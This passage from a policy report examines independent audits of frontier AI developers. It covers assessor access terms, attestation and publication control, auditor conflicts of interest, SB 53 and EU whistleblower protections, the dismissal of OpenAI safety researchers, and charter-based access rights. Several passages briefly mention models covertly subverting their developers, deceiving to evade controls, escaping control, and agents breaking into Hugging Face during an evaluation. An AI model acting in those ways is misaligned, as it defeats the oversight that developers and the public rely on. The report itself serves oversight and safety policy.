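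OpenAI's announcement of 16 November was more modest. ITPro quotes it as offering assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations of models. The new agreements also cover training records, monitoring and, in some cases, staff.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it receives | A notable limit |
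|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, intervention records, monitoring systems, researchers | OpenAI chooses the researchers and may withhold material |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | It covers a single run |
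| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, transcripts, safety documents | It may publish nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo has the clearest task. Under the terms thezvi quotes, it will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. The assessment is worth having because evidence could prove each claim false. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or roughly 500 working days if they all work full time, compared with 18 on site for the Hugging Face investigation.

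METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run. It had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A second, broader assessment by METR would examine OpenAI's monitoring, but it still depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

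Transluce published the terms of its access to OpenAI and writes that this access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff start in early December, and OpenAI must approve each of them. They can ask for more access as they work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions, so refusing a request exposes OpenAI to public criticism.

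Transluce's route to the directors is better still. It can raise disagreements with OpenAI's executives and then with the board's Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee if that isn't enough. The committee also receives the complete, unredacted findings, so part-time directors get technical evidence that no executive has edited, including evidence about internal-only models, which the public will not see. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to run a longer assessment, of about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would cover how OpenAI uses evaluation results when deciding whether to release a model.

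The agreements exclude much of what people at the company say to one another. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Thezvi adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. On the scale of assurance levels, the pilots look like AAL-1 audits with unusually deep technical access. To reach AAL-2, an auditor would have to examine how people at the company made their decisions.

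### When an employee's statement needs confirmation

Apollo may publish information from its discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that his team ran a safety test five times and reported only the best result. Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to this, and OpenAI declines. If Apollo's scope includes the logs of all five runs, it can prove the engineer's claim and publish it. Otherwise, it can report only that OpenAI would not confirm a statement relevant to the test, and readers would learn that something was wrong but not what it was.

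Some rule like this makes sense because the engineer may be mistaken or may have seen only part of the work, and a published error could damage both the company and the auditor. The rule also pushes auditors to look for records instead of relying on hearsay. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for giving assessors statements about things they have learned informally.

Financial auditors also collect written confirmations from management, but they use these alongside other evidence. A manager cannot keep a finding out of the auditor's report by refusing to sign. Under Apollo's terms, the company under review can block a finding this way whenever the only evidence is what someone said, as is often true of the facts auditors seek in interviews.

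A request for attestation may also reveal who talked, since OpenAI knows which employees Apollo has met. Staff will notice that risk, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute about dealings with outsiders. The auditor can reduce the risk by sending many statements at once, without names, and by including some it has already confirmed from records.

A developer could keep attestation but make it much less of a filter. It could promise a decision within five working days and require a named executive to give reasons for declining. It could also let the auditor send any unconfirmed statement to the board safety committee, and publish it, marked as unconfirmed, if two employees independently gave the same account.

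### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

Anthropic chose a commercial firm as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will lead the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says its evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys models. This promised access is broader than anything in OpenAI's November agreements, though OpenAI's terms look narrow partly because OpenAI and its assessors have published so many of them. In October, Anthropic and Faculty were still working out what the evaluators could access and how they would report.

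Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet.

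A large consultancy can provide more people than most non-profits, has long experience of handling clients' secrets and would easily survive the loss of one evaluation fee. But the joint business is the greater concern, because a harsh report could cost Accenture far more than the fee. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, so independence and transparency are critical. Publishing the contract would be a good way to show both.

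Unpaid work avoids that conflict. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, and Anthropic is discussing pilots with non-profits that would bring their own funding. But an unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer to invite it back, as METR and Redwood's admission shows, and few donors can pay for continuous audits of several companies.

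The prospect of an acquisition or a job with the developer can also give an assessor a conflict of interest that invoices don't show. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's refusal of so much money is some evidence of its independence. But a firm that hoped to be bought would have a reason to please the developer, so conflict declarations should cover talks about acquisitions and jobs as well as contracts.

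Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. They also want research into ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. OpenAI has included conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessments.

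Much of the problem comes from letting executives hire the auditors. In US listed companies, the board's audit committee, not management, appoints the financial auditor and sets its pay. A developer's board safety committee could do the same for its AI auditor, from a budget it sets before anyone knows the findings. Executives could still vet the team for security risks. To keep them from using vetting to select friendly assessors, the company should have to give the committee a specific reason for each person it rejects.

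### Who controls the report

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

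Both companies disputed parts of this description. Anthropic said it did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text. It said it redacts confidential information but lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

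Developers fear that an evaluator who has worked inside one company could take its secrets to a rival. The fear is reasonable, since rivals want to hire the same people who are qualified to do evaluations. Published details about training methods could also help competitors, even if nobody leaks anything, and a report on an unpatched security hole could help an attacker. OpenAI therefore included time to fix findings before publication among the seven principles it set out for assessors in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

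The same fact can be both a company secret and evidence of danger. For example, a training method that rewards a model for deceiving its users is valuable know-how as well as a safety finding. If the developer decides whether to treat such a fact as a secret or as evidence, it controls the part of the report that could hurt it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". In a public letter in September, evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

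Evaluators have the better argument for publishing their conclusions, though developers have the better argument for withholding certain details. A developer can protect a method by removing its description from a report while leaving in the statement that training rewarded deception. Apollo's terms come close to this. OpenAI may ask for evidence to be removed because it is confidential, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. Transluce can similarly say that restrictions mattered, but it can't publish any results about internal-only models, even results that reveal no sensitive details. This is the worst term in the published agreements, because a model's risks begin before its release.

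Publication terms have improved since 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that evaluators' results from pre-release testing were covered by a confidentiality agreement or needed its approval before publication. It also had the final say over what appeared in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model.

Some of the proposed protections against leaks would weaken the audit. One proposal in the talks was to have the developer's employees observe embedded teams as they work. An observer may be harmless while an evaluator reads source code, but would make an interview about a manager's decision nearly worthless. Another proposal was to bar evaluators from working at two developers at once. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* likewise bar subcontractors' staff from doing similar work for another AI lab at the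 same time without OpenAI's written approval.

Such a ban is tolerable if it applies to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not have investigated incidents at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and nobody would be able to compare the two. It would also make each evaluator depend on a single developer.

If the parties can't agree, an auditor can decline to give a conclusion. In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Scheming research*, its list of assessments. A contract should protect the auditor's right to decline and to publish the reason, so that a developer can't name the auditor in its publicity without saying that the auditor reached no conclusion.

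### What the law requires

California's SB 53 is in force but does not require an outside audit. According to Goyal and colleagues, it did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in either, because it defines critical safety incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation at the time. The outside investigation therefore took place only because OpenAI allowed it.

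As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol in a public register. Accreditation of this kind can keep out auditors who are unqualified or have conflicts of interest, but an accredited auditor still needs a separate right to see a developer's logs. The legislature had until 31 August 2026 to pass bills from that two-year session, so any proposal that had not passed by then needs a new bill.

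The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to requiring access. Signatories commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models for systemic risk. They are excused if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The Code is in use, but signing it is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. The commitment covers model testing, so it gives evaluators no general right to question staff about how the company decided on a release.

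The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on 23 July 2026, would, if passed, require developers of the most capable models to submit to review by independent verification organisations. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It had not yet had a hearing, but Representative Jay Obernolte hoped for one in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December.

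The same package would displace some state law. The office of Obernolte's co-author, Lori Trahan, said it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. A developer or auditor relying on Illinois's SB 315 should therefore check its current status and how much of it would survive the federal bill. A statute that requires an audit also has to establish which records the auditor may open, whom the auditor may question, who decides the matter when a company refuses, and what happens if the company keeps refusing.

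The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed in September, lists independent evaluation among its four measures but does not specify how it should work. OpenAI presents its November programme as part of meeting that commitment. The accord is voluntary and so vague that almost any outside review would satisfy it. For now, auditors have to secure most of their access by contract.

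### Terms to check in an audit contract

The terms below distinguish an independent audit from a visit supervised by the developer. Few auditors will get all of them in a first agreement. The right to publish what the developer refused should be the last one an auditor gives up, because it lets readers account for what is missing. The auditor should publish the agreed terms with the report. Transluce plans to do this using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for describing the conditions under which evaluators work.

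| Term | Independent audit | Supervised visit |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A board committee or outside body chooses the auditor; the company may object to individuals for stated security reasons | Executives choose the auditor and approve each team member |
| Money | The fee is fixed in advance, and the auditor has no other significant business with the developer | The auditor also sells to, or with, the developer |
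| Scope | The auditor can follow evidence to new questions | The developer must agree to every question |
| Records | The auditor searches live systems, including chat and incident tickets | The auditor reads what staff have selected |
| Models | The contract sets the depth of access, number of queries and computing time, and covers internal-only models | The contract promises "deep access" |
| Interviews | The auditor may question any relevant employee in private | The developer picks the employees or sends an observer |
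| Employees' statements | The auditor decides how to use them and marks any that are unconfirmed | Nothing appears unless the developer confirms it |
| Time | The auditor can return after an incident or a major change | Access ends on a fixed date |
| Refusals | The developer answers by a deadline with reasons, and the auditor may publish the refusal | The developer may refuse without explanation |
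| Report | The auditor controls the conclusions and marks every redaction | The developer approves the text |
| Directors | The board safety committee receives the full report from the auditor | Executives pass on a summary |

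## Reporting past managers and being protected for it

An auditor who is allowed to open any record still needs to know which ones to check. Employees often know, but they tend to tell a manager first. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Altman from twenty House Democrats, who cited The New York Times. According to the letter, two employees warned executives months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the two employees had also told the board safety committee, it could have asked for the monitoring records before the break-in.

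A whistleblower channel lets an employee report a danger or wrongdoing to someone other than his own manager. A report can be useful without proof, and the employee doesn't have to copy any files. "Look at the alerts from the May training run" is enough for a right holder to request the alerts and judge them for herself.

Whistleblower law can also make it safer for employees to answer safety staff's questions. California protects employees who report certain matters to a colleague with authority to investigate them. A written access right gives safety staff that authority, so an engineer who answers their questions can argue that he is making a protected disclosure, a report for which his employer may not legally punish him. Without a written right, the company could reply that the safety staff had no authority to investigate.

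### Designing the channel

California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide a "reasonable" internal process for anonymous reports, but leaves most of the design to them. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, warns that employees may avoid a channel run by the company's own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who could be the subject of a report. At OpenAI, Legal and Security help handle reports. A security team there also questioned three safety researchers about a suspected leak before the company dismissed them. Different people may handle reports and investigate leaks, but an employee deciding whether to report can't be sure of that.

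A safety report should therefore bypass managers and go to the board safety committee through an outside firm the committee hires. Unless the report is about her, the head of safety should receive it at the same time, because she can judge its importance and use her right of access the same day.

Anonymity is hard to preserve when only six people know about a training run. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the reporter, and that this is easier if only a small group may use the channel. A developer can open the channel to all staff and contractors, ban attempts to identify reporters, and let reporters answer follow-up questions through a numbered mailbox. The right holder may also reveal who the reporter is if she requests only the log that the report mentioned, so she should request a month's logs and read the one she needs.

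Anonymous reports are easier to abuse than signed ones, since a malicious reporter risks little. But someone with the right to open the logs can usually check a claim without knowing who made it.

SB 53 requires the company to update the reporter monthly on the investigation and its response, but sets no deadline for acknowledging a report. EU law requires an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months after that, which is slow when the next major model may be only months away. A developer could acknowledge reports within two working days. Within ten working days, it could also tell the reporter which records the right holder has requested, since the reporter may be the only person who can see that an important log is missing from the list.

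Directors also need to hear about reports. SB 53 requires the company to share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except with any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report. The exception applies only to the accused person, as Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains. A chief executive's subordinates could therefore still investigate a report about him. The company's own rules should send such a report to uninvolved directors and let them appoint the investigator. Urgent reports should reach the committee within a day, because one that arrives just after a quarterly update could otherwise wait almost three months.

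### What SB 53 gives employees

SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to California's Labor Code, which took effect in January 2026. Its strongest protections are for a "covered employee", whom section 1107, as FindLaw reproduces it, defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents are:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that causes death, injury or property loss
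- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A safety researcher who investigates strange training runs is very likely covered, while the engineer who ran them may not be. LawAI thinks the definition probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to the few who deal with catastrophic risks.

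Covered employees may report information if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows either a violation of SB 53's rules on transparency and incident reporting or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Under section 1107.2, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

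Under Section 1107.1, a covered employee may make these reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. A developer may not punish a covered employee for such a report or use a policy or contract to prevent it. It must also notify covered employees of their rights.

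Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code gives employees who are not covered a more general protection when they report suspected violations of the law. These can include violations of SB 53, so an engineer who sees a large developer break a promise in its published safety framework can report it without having to show that 50 people might die. This could have been the easier basis for a report by the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring, if the framework promised the monitoring they found missing.

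A covered employee may use the anonymous internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but section 1107.1 protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI points out that an honest employee with weak evidence could use the channel properly and still have no claim under that section if the company identified and punished her.

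The California Legislature exempted covered employees' reports to the state from the public-records law, though the Attorney General may share them with other authorities after considering trade secrets and security. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual summary of the reports without names, which should give the first indication of how much employees use the law. Even a well-founded report may achieve little if the danger it describes doesn't involve breaking the law, since LawAI finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene in such cases.

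### The late amendments

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics had sought. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill from the month it became law, lists the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections. Legislators also limited some categories of critical safety incident to incidents that actually cause harm.

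Removing contractors from SB 53's protections matters because developers often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses and to run safety evaluations. The law does not protect evaluation firms either. LawAI also criticises the threshold of 50 deaths as unprecedented and notes that New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

The case for the narrower law is partly political. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the committee says SB 53 was changed in response to its opponents' concerns. A law that protects some safety staff is better than another veto, though nobody can know whether Newsom would have signed a version that included contractors. LawAI adds that the people responsible for dealing with serious incidents are probably the best placed to judge the risks, so their reports should be better informed. Allowing fewer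 people to lawfully pass on secrets also makes a leak less likely. These are reasonable arguments for excluding salespeople, but not for excluding contractors who test the same models as employees.

### The EU rules and the federal bill

The EU protects a wider group. Since August 2026, its AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, shareholders and former employees. It also covers relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI notes that SB 53 leaves these relatives out. That omission could discourage reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

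A report must concern a breach of the law, not merely a danger. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so failing to do this is a breach.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on these models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language, and the Office can use it to ask them questions. The Office can also demand documents from a developer, and a good report can help it decide which ones to request. Protection against dismissal comes from the national laws that implement the directive, so an engineer employed in San Francisco could use the tool but probably could not rely on those laws if OpenAI then fired him.

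The US has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report security lapses that might let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law related to AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety.

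In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) want Congress to expand the current proposals. They note that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in 2024 that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

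Whether a safety warning is protected can depend on which law applies. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in early 2026 after she warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that safeguards against child exploitation were too weak, according to Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026). Her warnings would probably not have met SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but under the federal bill she could have argued that the company was failing to respond to a danger to public safety.

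### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. OpenAI was investigating the source of an article about the design of its Astra model. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

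Some facts are undisputed. Korbak was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him on Signal and on OpenAI's Slack. Wang had access to an executive's email account.

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had said wrong or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been campaigning against model designs that would hide a model's reasoning from people, and had discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised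 him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and that he then gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for repeatedly accessing the executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, in their letter, they also deny being the source of the Astra article.

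OpenAI says that the three broke its policies on sensitive information and that their safety concerns played no part in the firings, Hindustan Times reports. It first said, in a statement thezvi quotes, that they had mishandled information "outside established company procedures". It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, republished by KJZZ, 2026). The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes the company as alleging a "pattern of misconduct".

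OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. A research leader wrote to staff that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter. OpenAI also had a real interest to protect, because the suspected leak concerned the internal designs of its models, which are among its most closely guarded secrets.

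The researchers' account is more specific than OpenAI's and therefore easier to check. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it believes they mishandled, and the three say they never received a written explanation. As thezvi acknowledges, an employer can have legal and ethical reasons to keep such details private.

In their letter of 29 October, House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three researchers shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. The answers may reveal more about the dismissals. The lawmakers also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. No lawsuit or agency complaint by the researchers had become public by mid-November. This is weak evidence about the strength of their case, because California allows at least a year to file a retaliation complaint.

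In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In October, Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR, except in categories such as model architectures. Such a rule would have helped Korbak know what he could discuss, but it would not have permitted the kind of leak OpenAI suspected.

### Whether an outside evaluator is a protected recipient

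The dismissals raise the question of whether a company can punish an engineer for telling METR or another evaluator about a danger. The table shows whether the engineer would be protected under the laws in force and under the federal bill as Grassley introduced it.

| Law | Whom it protects | Who may receive the report | Does an outside evaluator count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered employees | The Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, and covered colleagues who can investigate | No, unless the evaluator is a federal authority |
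| Labor Code, s. 1102.5 | All employees | Government agencies, public bodies holding an inquiry, superiors, and colleagues who can investigate | No, unless the evaluator is a government agency |
| EU directive and AI Act | People who learn of a breach through their work | The company's reporting channel and the authorities; the public in limited cases | Only if the company has appointed the evaluator to run its channel |
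| Federal bill (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors, and colleagues who can investigate | No, unless the evaluator is a federal agency with the right powers |

Korbak's messages to METR and Greenblatt would therefore probably not have been protected disclosures, even if they were true and concerned a serious danger. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" in SB 53 includes members of Congress, so the law might not protect even a covered employee who contacted Casar's office.

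Balesni's conversations inside OpenAI fit the law better. A board member and a senior executive probably both count as people with authority over him. He would still have to show reasonable cause to believe he was revealing a specific and substantial danger. OpenAI could argue that he was describing a general worry about future designs. He could reply that people may fail to notice a model escaping their control if they cannot read its reasoning.

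An engineer who wants an evaluator to know something can more safely go through a member of the safety function whom the company has authorised to investigate. She can pass the information on under her own written authority to work with the evaluator. SB 53 protects the engineer's report to her if he is a covered employee and the danger is serious enough. What she can tell the evaluator depends on the company's rules, so these must specify what she may share and through which channels.

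A developer can also make it safe for employees to talk directly to evaluators. It can name the evaluators in its policies as permitted recipients, provide an approved messaging system, list the few secrets that staff must not share, and promise not to punish truthful answers. Such a promise is weaker than a statute, because the company writes it and may try to change it. But it would cover evaluators left out of all the laws, and employees would know the rules before they spoke.

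### How an employee proves retaliation

Retaliation is difficult to prove because an employer rarely admits to it and holds most of the evidence. Section 1107.1 makes it easier by dividing the burden of proof. The employee must first show that her protected report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the punishment, though it doesn't have to be the only reason or the main one. The employer must then meet a considerably higher standard, showing by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons.

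If Balesni sued over his internal advocacy, he could point to the timing, since he wrote his proposal by August and lost his job on 1 October. He could also ask whether OpenAI had dismissed other employees who used Signal but had not challenged its plans. OpenAI could answer with its written policies, the results of its investigation and examples of people it had disciplined for similar conduct. Its case would be much stronger if those people had never raised a safety concern.

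Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him for communicating with METR. Such a statement would normally be useful evidence of the employer's motive, but if his messages to METR were not protected disclosures, it could help OpenAI show that it had an independent reason to dismiss him. His case would be stronger if he could prove that his internal warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents also contributed to the dismissal.

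OpenAI fired a safety executive in early 2026. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove a case like hers was retaliation. They are right that it is difficult, but an employer must also be able to dismiss someone for misconduct after she has raised a concern.

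A developer that wants its staff to trust the channel can make these disputes easier to settle by giving every dismissed safety employee a written reason that identifies the act and the rule it allegedly broke. The board safety committee can also keep a dated record of reports and access requests, which would show whether a researcher lost her job just after asking for a log that could embarrass the company. The record would also protect the company if the investigation into her conduct had begun before she asked.

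### Why the remedy may come too late

Researchers usually lose access on the day they are dismissed. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. The company keeps the logs and continues the training run the researcher was investigating.

Under SB 53, the employee can seek relatively quick relief by asking a court for a temporary order against the retaliation while her case continues. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the court must consider whether the dismissal will discourage her colleagues from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. But the developer can still dismiss her for unrelated conduct, and section 1107.1 does not expressly entitle her to regain her old access. The developer might put her on paid leave or move her to another project while the court decides.

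A full lawsuit can easily take more than a year, during which a developer may release several models. Damages and legal fees can compensate the researcher, but they cannot restore her chance to examine those models before release. The state's fine for retaliation is also a weak deterrent, since LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation and a large frontier developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million.

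The access right should therefore belong to the safety function as well as the researcher. When she leaves for any reason, her open requests should pass to a colleague the same day, with their original deadlines. The company should preserve her notes and the records she asked for. Within a few days, a member of the board safety committee should interview her without executives present and ask what she was looking for and what she had not yet received.

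## Securing the right against charter changes and contracts

A colleague can take over a dismissed researcher's requests only if the access right still exists. The right therefore has to be in a document that executives cannot change alone, even when an investor makes removing the right a condition of funding. The company also has to make sure its other contracts don't weaken the right.

### Seven places to put it

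The table ranks the options from the hardest to remove to the easiest. The entries on shares, charters and bylaws describe Delaware companies.

| Where the right sits | Who can remove it | Who can sue to enforce it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature, usually by simple majority; a federal law can also displace a state one | The regulator, and anyone else whom the statute allows to sue | Everyone within its scope, whatever their contracts provide |
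| Settlement with a public authority | The authority and the company together, usually in writing | The authority | Whoever signed it |
| Special share class, defined in the charter | The board and the stockholders, but only if the holder of the special shares also consents | The holder | The company, its directors and its stockholders |
| Ordinary charter clause | The board proposes, and a majority of the voting power approves, or more if the charter requires it | Stockholders | The company, its directors and its stockholders |
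| Contract with an outside body, such as a controlling nonprofit | Both parties, unless a termination clause lets one of them leave after giving notice | The other party | The companies that signed |
| Bylaws | A majority of the stockholders' votes, or the board alone if the charter allows it | Stockholders | The company, its directors, officers and stockholders |
| Company policy | Usually executives, without a vote or notice | Usually nobody | Employees, as far as their contracts require them to follow it |

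Special shares and ordinary clauses are both set out in the charter, but special shares protect the right better because their holder can block a change that every other stockholder supports. A contract with an outside body protects the right better than the bylaws do because the company cannot change the contract alone, whereas many boards can rewrite their bylaws at a single meeting. This assumes that the outside body is independent, since people who run both organisations could cancel the contract as easily as amend a bylaw.

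Another advantage of a charter is that it is public. Delaware companies file every amendment with the state, so outsiders can find out when a company removes a right. For OpenAI, they would need to check the certificate of incorporation, which is its legal charter, rather than the "OpenAI Charter", which is a statement of principles. Those principles include a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that this promise would legally bind the PBC only if the certificate contained it.

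Drafters tend to focus on who can remove a right and overlook who can sue to enforce it. Delaware courts treat a charter as a contract among the company, its directors and its stockholders, so a researcher who owns no shares probably cannot enforce a clause in it. A researcher who owns shares would still have to sue her employer. The right therefore needs an outside holder, such as a nonprofit or a trust, that can sue and afford lawyers.

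If no statute grants the right, the best arrangement uses three documents. The charter can attach the right to a special share and let the shareholder name the people who may use the right. A contract between the shareholder and the company can set deadlines and remedies, and a board policy can list the types of record covered. The board can then update the list but cannot remove the right.

### What a Delaware charter may contain

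Section 102(b)(1) of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets a charter define or limit the powers of the company, its directors and its stockholders in almost any way that is not contrary to Delaware law. Section 141(a) puts the board in charge of the business "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the charter. A charter can therefore take some decisions away from directors or give them to someone else.

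An access right needs much less than that. The directors still decide whether to train or release a model, while the researcher only reads records and questions employees. A charter clause that grants this access should be legally safe.

A clause that stops a training run until safety staff receive a record goes further, because it temporarily takes a business decision away from the directors. A company that wants this remedy should put it in the charter, since a court might strike down a bylaw that prevents directors from using their own judgement.

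### Whether someone can sign information rights away

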